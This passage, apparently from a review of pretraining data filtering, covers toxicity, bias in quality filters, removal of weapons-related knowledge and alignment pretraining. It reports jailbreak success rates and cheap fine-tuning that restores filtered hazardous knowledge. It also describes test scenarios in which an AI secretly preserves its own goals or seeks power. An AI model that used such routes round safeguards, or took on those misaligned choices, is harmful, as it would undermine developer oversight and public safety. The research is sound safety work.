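A model trained on the corpus after filtering had removed more than half the text answered questions slightly better than one trained on all of it. But every quality filter increased toxic output. One explanation is that the classifier favours book-like text, which is often profane or sexual. Removing books from the Pile did reduce toxic output by 6.2%, and removing Wikipedia raised it by 4.2%. However, the inverse filter, which removed the most book-like pages, also raised toxic output, and the researchers have no explanation for this. Quality filtering also lowered scores on questions about books by up to 6.7%, although the classifier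 rates books among the best text.

A model's toxicity depends on filters that developers chose for other reasons. Longpre and colleagues listed 17 well-known models, from BERT (2018) to LLaMA (2023), and found that developers used a quality filter for all of them but a toxicity filter for only four. They suggest that developers keep enough toxic text for a model to learn to recognise it, and reduce toxic output after pretraining.

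### Adding toxic text on purpose

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a stronger version of that idea. They trained models with about 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan share rose from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, which raised the total from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. Because the amount of C4 stayed the same, differences between the models could not come from a loss of ordinary text. The team trained each version twice.

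Their reasoning starts from how a model stores concepts. Researchers can often find a direction in a model's internal numbers that corresponds to a concept such as toxicity. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

E<sub>i</sub> = max |v<sub>i</sub> · v<sub>j</sub>|, over all j other than i

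Each v is a vector of length 1, so E is 0 if the concept is independent of all others and 1 if its vector lies along the same line as another's. If toxicity overlaps with informal speech, pushing a model away from toxicity will also make its informal writing worse. In a toy network that had to fit 12 features into four dimensions, a rare feature became much less entangled as the network saw more examples of it.

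The same seemed to happen with toxicity in the larger models. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the internal numbers of each attention head, a component that draws information from earlier tokens. In the model trained with 25% 4chan text, these classifiers were on average about one percentage point better at detecting toxic input than in the model trained without 4chan text. More importantly, the model trained with 4chan text had more heads that specialised in toxicity.

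Li and colleagues then used activation steering, which shifts the numbers in selected heads away from the toxic direction while the model writes. They steered 30 heads at three strengths. The toxicity columns below show Perspective-based scores from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, Toxigen and RealToxicityPrompts. The last column measures the damage to ordinary prediction, converted here from the loss the paper reports:

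| Training text | Steering | Toxigen | RealToxicityPrompts | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | none | 41.4 | 31.2 | 13.5 |
| C4 only | weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 13.9 |
| C4 only | medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 15.2 |
| C4 only | strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 17.8 |
| 10% 4chan | none | 49.5 | 46.1 | 13.7 |
| 10% 4chan | weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 14.2 |
| 10% 4chan | medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 17.3 |
| 10% 4chan | strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 25.3 |

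Without steering, the model trained with 4chan text was more toxic than the C4 model. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the C4 model was with medium steering, and it also predicted ordinary text better. Strong steering produced the lowest toxicity scores in the table but nearly doubled the model's perplexity.

The benefit peaked at 10% 4chan text. Above that share, toxicity after steering rose again but stayed below that of the C4 model. Li and colleagues expect the best share to differ for other models and advise developers to find it experimentally.

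With ordinary post-training, the benefit of 10% 4chan text depended on the method. It lowered the Toxigen score only from 39.3 to 37.6 after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, but from 38.9 to 27.5 after direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. Automatically generated prompts designed to elicit harmful answers succeeded about 80% of the time without steering, whatever the training text. With strong steering, they succeeded 46% of the time against the C4 model and 38.5% against the model with 10% 4chan text.

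These results do not show that developers should stop removing toxic text from web data. 4chan is one forum with a distinctive style, and adding it deliberately differs from leaving scattered toxic pages in a crawl. The gain also depends on steering, which anyone who downloads an open-weight model can switch off. In this experiment, doing so leaves a model more toxic than one trained on C4 alone.

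### Rewriting harmful text

Other researchers want models to learn about harmful subjects without reading the original pages. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on a mixture that included FineWeb-Edu. They rated text from 0 (safe) to 5 with two classifiers and used the higher rating, because they preferred false alarms to missed harm. They then built up the training text in steps:

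1. They kept only text with a rating of 0.
2. They had a language model rewrite text rated 1 to 3 with explanations of why it is sensitive. A page that displayed a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains lynching to a child.
3. They turned text rated 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and gives its reasons.
4. They turned those dialogues into articles with a moral lesson.

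After pretraining, every model received the same instruction training, including examples of refusing harmful requests. At that point, almost none of them complied with harmful requests. The team then trained the models on school mathematics problems, which have nothing to do with safety but are known to weaken refusals. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests afterwards:

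| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Everything, unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only text rated 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten text added | 33.6% |
| With refusals added | 25.1% |
| With moral lessons added | 20.0% |

Filtering alone made the models less safe by this measure. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe text cannot learn how to respond to it, though the smaller and narrower corpus may also have contributed. The later steps added refusal dialogues, which directly teach the behaviour that the test measures, so the drop from 33.6% to 20.0% is evidence for teaching safety early in training, not for removing text.

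The researchers also tried labelling unsafe passages by inserting a special marker at about 5% of positions. At generation time, they discarded the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to the marker, which reduced the success rate to about 8%. When they added the marker only during later training, the rate was about 30%.

Two smaller studies from 2026 compare rewriting and removal by other measures. *Detoxification for LLM* describes a method that finds toxic phrases in a corpus and rewrites them while preserving the meaning. The method reduced the probability of toxic output from 0.42 to 0.18 in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 XL had already been pretrained, so the result is probably better evidence about further training than about training a model from scratch on a rewritten corpus.

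*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reports the opposite preference. In BabyLM, a small training corpus, 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Rewriting them with a large language model slightly improved performance but barely reduced the trained model's social bias. Deleting them reduced bias significantly and performance slightly. The researchers also deleted an equal number of harmless sentences, a control that Longpre and colleagues lacked. Performance fell by the same amount, but bias fell less. In this case, the performance loss came from having less text, and removing toxic text in particular reduced the bias.

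### Why the experiments disagree

The three main studies all used models with between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters, so model size explains little of their disagreement. They differ more in what happened after pretraining and in what they counted as harm.

| Study | Change to the training text | Training or steering before the main safety test | Measure of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | toxic documents removed | none | toxic language |
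| Li and colleagues | 4chan posts added | steering or post-training | toxic language |
| Maini and colleagues | harmful text removed, rewritten or labelled | safety training, then mathematics | compliance with harmful requests |

A model without post-training tends to write text like its training data, so removing toxic documents makes the model less toxic, as Longpre et al. and Li et al. agree. But once developers steer a model or teach it to refuse, its knowledge of toxic text can help it avoid producing such text. Li et al.'s steering results and Maini et al.'s result for filtering alone both suggest this.

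Toxic language is also different from compliance with harmful requests. Perspective would give polite instructions for stealing someone's identity a low toxicity score, but Maini and colleagues would count them as a failure. They would count a rude refusal as a success, even though Perspective would give it a high toxicity score.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) suspect in *Deep Ignorance* that filtering cannot reliably prevent tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime, because these require no precise information. Filtering may work better against specific dangerous knowledge, which a later section covers. They also tested several of Maini and colleagues' models and found that filtering did not consistently make them harder to corrupt by further training. Prompts containing a few examples of harmful answers still got past the models' safeguards.

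All of these models are far smaller than current ones such as Beam, which has 501 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them for each token. A larger model might learn to recognise toxicity from far fewer examples, in which case strict filtering would do less harm than these experiments suggest. Nobody has published the same comparison at that scale.

### Open pipelines in 2025 and 2026

Recent open projects combine filtering with later safety training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* says that Reflection filtered harmful content and personal information out of the pretraining text, then used post-training to teach the model to handle harmful requests and attempts to trick it. In Reflection's own tests, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. These results reflect both filtering and post-training, so they cannot show how much the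 pretraining filter contributed.

Blocklists and word lists are still a common first step. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) calls domain blocklists an efficient safeguard but warns that they and keyword matching can accidentally remove a large amount of data. These filters also miss harmful text. FineWeb's developers used simple rules against toxic content, but Maini and colleagues still found enough pages rated 4 or 5 in FineWeb to build their refusal dialogues.

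Some teams use a classifier they can run themselves. According to Stranisci and Hardmeier, Dolma's developers filtered the corpus, on which AI2 trained its OLMo models, with fastText models trained to detect hate speech. Dolma's developers also checked how their toxicity classifier treats different dialects of English, which few teams do. Maini and colleagues have released their own safety classifier and propose that every new corpus come with a "data safety report card" showing how its text is distributed across the safety ratings and how often harmful phrases from 14 categories occur. A developer could then decide whether to remove the text, rewrite it or leave it in.

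Downloadable classifiers will matter more once Perspective closes. Longpre and colleagues used Perspective both to filter text and to grade models, and Li and colleagues used it for grading. From January 2027, anyone repeating either experiment will need a different classifier, so a change in the results could come from the new classifier rather than the models.

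## Whose writing the filters remove

Filters designed to catch abuse, spam and bad prose remove more of some people's writing than of others'. To audit a filter for this difference, researchers collect text whose authors or subjects they know something about, run the filter over it and compare the removal rates. Most audits do not involve training a language model on the remaining text, so their results show what a corpus lacks but not how that affects a model's behaviour.

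### What C4's word list removed

C4's word list began as a way to keep a search engine from suggesting rude words. It contains "sex" and "porn" as well as slurs. Dodge and colleagues took 100,000 random documents that the list had removed and grouped them by vocabulary into 50 clusters. Only 16 clusters, containing 31% of the documents, were mainly sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. Longer documents are more likely to contain a listed word, which may explain some of these removals.

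The team also tested which identity terms were associated with removal. They used 22 search patterns for gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, and computed the pointwise mutual information for each:

PMI = log [p(mentioned and removed) / (p(mentioned) × p(removed))]

The value is 0 if the list removes pages with the term at the average rate, and positive if it removes them at a higher rate. Words for sexual orientation, including "heterosexual" as well as "gay" and "lesbian", had the highest values. The researchers then read a sample of 50 removed pages. In that sample, 22% of the pages that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating.

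The differences between dialects of English were larger:

| Label of the document | Share that the list removed | Share of C4 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

Dodge and colleagues labeled each text using a model that Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues had built in 2016 from 60 million tweets with known locations. The model links the words in a tweet to census figures on race and ethnicity for the place it came from. For a new text, it gives a probability for each of the four categories in the table, and the most probable one became the label. Dodge and colleagues did not try to identify each author's race, which they considered infeasible and ethically questionable.

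The labels may be wrong because web pages differ from tweets and because a word can be common in a neighbourhood without being part of a dialect. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested the labels with three native speakers of African American English who had studied linguistics. The speakers judged 1,054 texts from C4 that the tweet-trained model had labelled as African American English. They found features of the dialect in 44.7% of the texts where the model's probability was between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23.0% of those where it was above 0.9. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms or of musicians such as Lil Wayne.

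Errors on this scale make the 42% hard to interpret. Suppose the list removes 42 of every 100 pages labeled as the dialect, but only 45 of those 100 are really in it. If the list removes the 55 mislabeled pages at the rate for White-aligned English, it removes about 3 of them and 39 of the genuine pages, which is 87% of the genuine pages. If the mislabeled pages are mostly rap lyrics and the list removes 33 of them, it removes only 9 of the genuine pages, or 20%.

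A second check by Deas and colleagues supports the direction of the finding, though not its size. They searched C4 for 17 grammatical constructions, such as leaving out "is" in "he running", using a program that detects grammar rather than typical vocabulary. All 17 were rarer in the version filtered with the word list.

The word list also explains only part of why the dialect is so rare in C4. Deas and colleagues found that documents labeled as the dialect make up 0.07% of C4 with the list applied and still only 0.11% without it. C4's other filters, or the crawl itself, must account for the rest of the shortage.

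Dodge and colleagues expect models trained on a corpus filtered with a word list to perform poorly on text from and about minorities, though they did not train any models to test this. They advise against using word lists at all.

### School newspapers and GPT-3's classifier

In sociolinguistics, a language ideology is a set of shared, often unspoken beliefs about language that justify how a society uses it, such as the belief that a newspaper's prose is more correct than a teenager's. Gururangan, Card and colleagues argue in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) that anyone who treats a body of text as high quality adopts a language ideology, whether or not they state it. GPT-3's developers chose Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit as their high-quality text. In an open copy of the Reddit-linked collection, 1% of the websites supplied 75% of the documents, and large British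 and American news outlets were the most common sources.

To find out whose writing this choice favours, the researchers needed texts of one kind by people from many places. They collected 910,000 articles that 1,410 US high school newspapers had published between 2010 and 2019, all on websites built from the same template. They matched the schools with census and education records, then scored each article with their own copy of GPT-3's classifier, built from OpenAI's description. A regression on 968 of the schools estimated the effect of each factor with the others held constant. The effects are in points on a scale from 0 to 100:

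| Difference between two schools | Effect on the average score |
|---|---|
| County's population is 14 percentage points more urban | +1 |
| 17 percentage points more local adults have degrees | +1 |
| Local homes are worth twice as much | +1 |
| School has four times as many students | +1 |
| School is public, not private | +1.5 |

Each effect is modest, but they add up. One public school might have 2,000 students in a fully urban county where 60% of adults have degrees and the median home costs $800,000. Another might have 250 students in a county that is 80% rural, where 15% of adults have degrees and the median home costs $100,000. The regression predicts a score about 13 points higher for the first school. Under GPT-3's sampling rule, an article that scores 30 is about twice as likely to be kept as one that scores 17.

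All these factors together explained only 14% of the variance in the schools' scores. Subject matter had much larger effects. In a separate analysis of 10,000 opinion pieces, articles about Donald Trump and elections scored 35 points higher than articles about food, and articles about sport 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, while using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by 5. The comparison of schools did not control for subject, so part of the advantage of richer areas may come from what their students choose to write about.

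If the scores measured quality in a sense that most readers would accept, they should agree with other judgments of writing. Gururangan and colleagues tried three:

- They scored 9,900 articles from factually reliable news sources and 7,700 from unreliable ones, and found no significant difference.
- On 12,100 essays from an English proficiency exam, the classifier's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' grades. The question mattered far more. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate scored much higher than essays on whether to travel in a group.
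- Among books that had won a Pulitzer Prize, poetry and plays scored lower than fiction and nonfiction, and lower even than fan fiction.

The news result matters most for a language model because this kind of filter lets false reports through if they read like journalism.

The school sample leaves out schools too poor to run a website and probably some rich ones that built their own. Teachers may have edited some of the articles, and the census figures describe an area, not the student who wrote the piece. School news is also a narrow genre, so the effects may differ in size for forums or personal blogs.

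### Ten filters on ten million websites

Many websites have an "about" page where the owners describe themselves. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, used these pages to learn who wrote 10.3 million websites in Common Crawl. Programs labelled each site's subject and whether it was the work of an individual or an organisation. Where possible, they also labelled the country and, for individuals, the occupation. The team then took another page at random from each site and ran ten filters on it: four quality classifiers, CCNet's perplexity score, the Gopher rules and four language identifiers.

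The four quality classifiers differed only in the examples of good text used to train them. The researchers asked which pages a developer would keep by taking only the top-scoring 10%, and which they would lose by dropping the lowest-scoring 10%. If a classifier's scores were unrelated to subject, the developer would keep or drop 10% of the pages in every subject.

| Examples of good text | Subject with the most pages in the top tenth | Subject with the most pages in the lowest tenth |
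|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages | news and media (27%) | homes (21%) |
| Reddit-linked pages | news and media (32%) | real estate (20%) |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | news and media (28%) | personal blogs (21%) |
| Wikipedia | research and universities (26%) | cleaning and other services (22%) |

The classifiers filtered largely by subject, and their training examples determined which subjects and occupations scored well. The classifier trained on Reddit-linked pages put 43% of game developers' pages in its top tenth and 31% of home inspectors' pages in its bottom tenth. The one trained on Wikipedia scored composers' and sopranos' pages higher than wedding planners'. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored lower on all five model-based quality filters, but the relationship was weak.

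All ten filters favoured individuals' pages over organisations'. The Gopher rules, for example, removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals'. Lucy and colleagues had expected the reverse, because organisations can pay editors and individuals write more colloquially. Many organisations are businesses whose pages list products, a subject that scored badly. But when the team compared sites on the same subject, every filter except the classifier trained on pages that Wikipedia cites still favoured individuals. Organisations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive, and contained more strings that were not words.

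The language identifiers removed pages from some regions more often than others, even though every page in the study had already passed one English test. At a cutoff that removed about 5% of pages overall, CLD2 removed pages associated with Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as those associated with Northern Europe. Subject explains some of this, because 29.2% of the East Asian sites belonged to a cluster about equipment and product quality, which scored low everywhere. Even with subject and length controlled for, Asian pages had the lowest English scores of any continent on all four identifiers.

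They read the paragraphs that the tools had not recognised as English and found two reasons. Some paragraphs were in English but full of names of products, people or places. Others were in Chinese or another local language, because the page served readers of both that language and English. A filter that classifies the whole page then discards the English text as well.

The team found no significant link between a country's gross domestic product and its filter scores. This is compatible with the regional skew, since Eastern Asia includes rich countries such as Japan. But it means the effect of local wealth found in the US school newspapers may not hold between countries.

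The study probably understates the regional skew, because the first English test had already removed the pages hardest to recognise as English. The researchers also ran each filter alone, but in a real pipeline later filters may reinforce or counteract the biases of earlier ones.

### Mentions of women and minorities

Audits from 2025 and 2026 also find that filters affect some groups more than others, but the most affected group depends on the filter. Stranisci and Hardmeier also broke down their removal rates for mentions of named people into four groups. They use "post-colonial" for people from formerly colonised countries and from minorities such as African Americans.

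| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| fastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Quality classifier trained on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier trained on Reddit-linked pages | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The word list and the toxicity classifier removed more mentions of women, while both quality classifiers removed more mentions of men. The quality classifiers also removed far more text. If a developer applied the word list and then the Reddit-based classifier, and the two acted independently, 64% of the mentions of Western women and 54% of the mentions of Western men would remain. Women's share of these mentions would rise, although the word list alone lowers it.

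Pornography accounts for part of the word list's effect on women. Among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not among the top five for Western women before filtering. The audit counts the people mentioned in a text, so it cannot show whether the filters remove more writing by women.

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) report how often filters flagged sentences that mention gender or regional origin. C4's word list flagged 76.8% of sentences about transgender people and 48.5% of those about cisgender people. It also flagged 61.4% of sentences about women, 47.3% of those about men and 99.3% of those about Central Americans. By contrast, a list of slurs flagged sentences about transgender people less often than those about cisgender people, and the toxicity classifier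 from the Dolma corpus flagged only 8.1% of sentences about Central Americans.

The researchers computed these rates only among sentences that at least one of their four filters had flagged, so the rates don't measure the share of all sentences about a group that a filter would remove. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 sentences about each of two groups. The filters flag 20 sentences about the first group, 15 of them through the word list, and 60 about the second, 30 of them through the word list. The word list's rates would be 75% for the first group and 50% for the second, even though it flagged 1.5% of all the sentences about the first group and 3% of those about the second.

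Stranisci and colleagues also asked two linguistics students which of 500 sentences they would remove. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that the filters flagged. One of these, which Dolma's classifier had flagged, explained how to scrape a wart to examine it. The researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed, so the students would probably have agreed with the filters more often on ordinary flagged text.

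### Educational scores and other languages

Deas and colleagues tested 16 newer language, toxicity and quality filters on pages from RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered web corpus. Thirteen gave lower scores to text labelled as African American English than to text labelled as White-aligned. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as an example of good text, which is surprising because few Wikipedia articles sound like everyday speech. In a second test, on sources known to contain African American English, 11 of the 16 filters scored transcripts of conversations higher than song lyrics and tweets.

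The first test used only pages with a label probability of at least 0.8, the range in which native speakers had found the dialect in less than a third of C4 texts. Many of the low scores may therefore belong to lyrics and keyword lists. The same doubt applies to FineWeb-Edu, which had the smallest share of labeled texts of any corpus in the study, 0.0009% compared with about 0.03% in FineWeb. A filter for school-level teaching material should discard song lyrics in any dialect, so this thirtyfold drop may partly reflect their removal. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz showed that FineWeb-Edu's classifier rewards an encyclopedic style, but they did not measure whose writing it removes.

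English quality classifiers behave inconsistently on other languages. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) compares median scores for English and non-English sites. DCLM's classifier gave non-English sites 0.289 and English sites 0.001. FineWeb-Edu's scores were nearly equal (0.211 and 0.203), while a classifier from NVIDIA's Nemotron family scored English sites higher (0.487 against 0.369). The high DCLM scores are probably an error, since that classifier learned from word counts in mostly English text. The error rarely matters in DCLM's own pipeline, which removes other languages first, but it could mislead a developer who applied the classifier to a multilingual crawl.

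A classifier that works in every language still needs a suitable threshold for each. *propella-1* (2026) compares six European languages in FineWeb2 and finds that their pages differ in how commercial and how informative they are, although all went through the same pipeline.

Before any quality filter runs, language identification removes some text because it is written in an unexpected alphabet. Many speakers of South Asian languages type them in Latin letters. According to *Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification* (2025), identifiers assign lower confidence scores to such text, so confidence thresholds are more likely to remove it. The multilingual corpus mC4 includes romanised text in six languages that normally use other scripts, but Hindi is the only South Asian language among them.

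In *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) did train language models, to find out whether an English standard of quality would reduce a model's knowledge of other cultures. They translated about 5 million web documents in 100 languages into English, scored the translations with FineWeb-Edu's classifier, and trained a small network to predict those scores from the original texts. They then trained the language models on the top-scoring tenth of pages in each language.

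They compared this classifier with one trained on good examples in many languages. Small models trained from scratch in Chinese, Japanese, French or Portuguese averaged 36.0% on questions about regional knowledge with the adapted English classifier and 35.3% with the multilingual one. On a test of cultural knowledge, 8-billion-parameter models scored 61.6% and 61.4%, respectively. With a version of the classifier trained only on English pages, the score was slightly lower, at 59.3%.

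These results are evidence that filtering by a translated English standard does not have to erase local knowledge. The evidence is weaker for the larger models, which had already trained on 9.5 trillion tokens before the researchers added 63 billion filtered ones. The tests also cover only facts and customs, so they would not detect a model that answers questions about Brazil well but misunderstands people who write in a regional dialect.

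### Writers who would rather be left out

Lucy and colleagues point out that some people would prefer to keep their work out of training data, because of copyright or because nobody asked for their consent. None of the ten filters they tested accounts for this preference. A quality classifier may keep articles from a newspaper that objects, and discard the site of a wedding planner who would be glad to be included.

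Deas and colleagues raise a similar concern about adding more African American English to a corpus, because collecting it without the speakers' involvement could threaten their privacy or reinforce a caricature. The three native speakers thought that 51% of the C4 texts containing features of the dialect were probably not by a native speaker. Some came from companies imitating the dialect on social media. Deas and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which African American users preferred chatbots that reply in mainstream English. These users may want a model to understand the dialect without writing in it.

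## What filtering does to a model's knowledge and values

A model might still learn the same things from the text a filter leaves in, and post-training might erase any difference the filter made. The evidence differs for knowledge and for dispositions. Knowledge means specific facts, such as the boiling point of a solvent. A disposition, or propensity, is a tendency to behave in a certain way, such as answering rudely or deceiving a user.

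### Removing hazardous knowledge

The team behind *Deep Ignorance* wanted a model that knows little about subjects related to biological weapons but is otherwise normal. Their filter has three steps:

1. A language model extracts key terms from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology.
2. A program looks for these terms in every document in the corpus and keeps any document with fewer than two. About 92% of documents pass at this point.
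3. A classifier, which the team trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, reads the rest and keeps those it rates as harmless.

The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, mostly from DCLM. The stricter of two filters skipped the classifier and removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, or 8.4% of the web documents. The looser filter used the classifier only on the last 50 billion tokens, which were selected from more instructive text. It removed 5.0% of the documents there, compared with 9.4% for the stricter filter. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

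To measure the effect, the team used WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of facts that are harmless in themselves but related to dangerous work. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the team dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a second format, in which the model sees each option separately and a program compares how predictable each one is to the model.

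The filtered models did no better than chance in the second format and scored below the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice questions. They showed no clear loss on tests of common sense, reading and exam subjects outside biology. However, the team had stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the original test, which is not far above the score for always picking the longest answer. The experiment therefore shows that a filter can keep a modest amount of knowledge out of a fairly weak model.

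Anthropic ran a similar experiment on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report that filtering reduced accuracy on harmful questions by 33% relative to chance. The actual scores were 33.7% without the filter and 30.8% with it, on a test where guessing gets 25%:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 = 0.33

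The filter therefore removed a third of the model's small advantage over guessing. The drop is well outside the stated margin of 0.4 points on each score. Tests of general knowledge, prose and code showed no significant loss, and results in mathematics were too noisy to interpret. The post describes the model only as medium-sized.

Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier's accuracy can be a poor guide to its effect on a model. They tested several classifiers on harmful and harmless documents written by language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions was the most accurate, with an F1 of 0.96, compared with 0.94 for a much smaller classifier that they had fine-tuned on labelled examples. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they combined it with the small classifier in a two-step filter. The model they trained on the filtered data answered the harmful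 questions slightly better than one trained on unfiltered data. The small classifier was a more effective filter on its own. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial test documents.

### How long the ignorance lasts

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, so its safeguards have to survive more training. *Deep Ignorance* first tested this by training its models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the removed subjects. The filtered models stayed ignorant of those subjects, but the same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text.

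The team then trained the models on the kind of text that the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with post-training safeguards alone. Such a run still costs only about 50 dollars in computing time, according to an estimate by Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. Suitable data may be a bigger obstacle. WMDP's datasets and tests cost over 200,000 dollars by its creators' estimate, although researchers can now apply for access to them.

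Maiwald and colleagues studied filtering in models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at predictions about viral proteins, especially the larger models, but barely affected most other predictions. Further training on the removed data restored nearly all of the lost ability, and even for the largest model this cost less than $80 in computing time.

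The resources needed for recovery also rose with model size, so they could become substantial for much larger models. The estimate leaves out the work of finding the data, most of which is public in this field. The tests measured prediction rather than the ability to cause harm, and the researchers trained each model only once.

A filtered model can also use knowledge supplied in its prompt. *Deep Ignorance* tested filtered models on 1,000 questions about the removed subjects, and they did well when given a passage containing the answer to each question. A search tool could supply the same passages. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented the filtered models from using the passages, but no combination of safeguards withstood both further training and supplied passages together.

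### Changing how the training text describes AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether text about AI systems affects a model's dispositions. Science fiction and safety research often describe AI systems that deceive people or seek power. A model trained on such text and then addressed as an AI assistant might predict that it should behave the same way.

One study trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of web and other text, changing only the material about AI. One model received the ordinary text. For another, a blocklist removed 9.3% of the web documents to filter out discussion of AI and negative portrayals of other non-human minds. Two more received the ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.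 Another model received the filtered text plus the documents showing good behavior.

The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a scenario with an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, an AI system designing its successor can make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly preserve its own goals in it. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in 2,671 questions, which came from articles and similar sources. The other 1,503 questions came from textbooks and had no matching documents.

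Every model then received the same post-training, first on about two million example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action on the article-based questions. The last column shows the results when the models were also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training text | Before post-training | After post-training | After, with the instruction |
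|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 30.8% | 27.7% |
| Ordinary plus negative documents | 50.8% | 26.9% | 20.9% |
| Ordinary plus positive documents | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Filtered plus positive documents | 4.2% | 15.6% | 7.3% |

Filtering alone lowered the rate by about 14 points before post-training and by 4 to 6 points afterwards. Positive documents lowered it by more than 35 points before post-training and by more than 20 afterwards. With positive documents in the corpus, filtering lowered the rate by another 5 points before post-training but had no consistent effect afterwards. Positive documents also reduced the rate on the textbook questions from 40% to 6% before post-training.

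Unexpectedly, after post-training, the model trained on the negative documents chose the misaligned action less often than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that examples of bad behaviour can make that behaviour easier to train away, as Li and colleagues found when they added 4chan posts. But the benefit is not reliable, because when the negative documents appeared only in the last tenth of pretraining, the model chose the misaligned action 44.6% of the time after post-training.

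The 44.7% rate of misaligned choices for the model trained on ordinary text may partly reflect guessing. A model that chose at random would pick the misaligned action half the time. So would a model that always picked the first option, because the researchers asked every question with the options in both orders. The model trained on ordinary text was the most sensitive to this order. The researchers also had the budget for only one training run per mixture, and they tested choices between two written options, which is much simpler than acting over a long task.

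The safety examples used in post-training mostly concerned misuse and toxic content, not deception or seeking power, so better-matched examples might have reduced the gap between models. Among the positive texts, stories with a virtuous AI character, including a rewritten *Huckleberry Finn*, helped much less than documents about specific dilemmas.

The effect was less persistent in a smaller experiment. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 3,000 synthetic documents that linked AI assistants with compassion for animals. This model scored 77% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40% for a version trained on questions and answers. The advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated instruction examples. Brazilek and Tidmarsh used roughly a thousandth as many synthetic tokens as Tice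 and colleagues and added them after ordinary pretraining, so their result doesn't rule out a longer-lasting effect from larger amounts.

### Values that reward models inherit

Developers often use a reward model in post-training to score a chatbot's answers. They train it on pairs of answers in which people, or sometimes other models, have marked the better one, so its scores should reflect those preferences. But they usually build the reward model from an existing language model, which may already favour some values over others.

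In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer. They then compared the ranks of words from two lists that psychologists compiled. One list contains words about agency, such as "freedom" and "success", and the other contains words about communion, such as "love" and "family".

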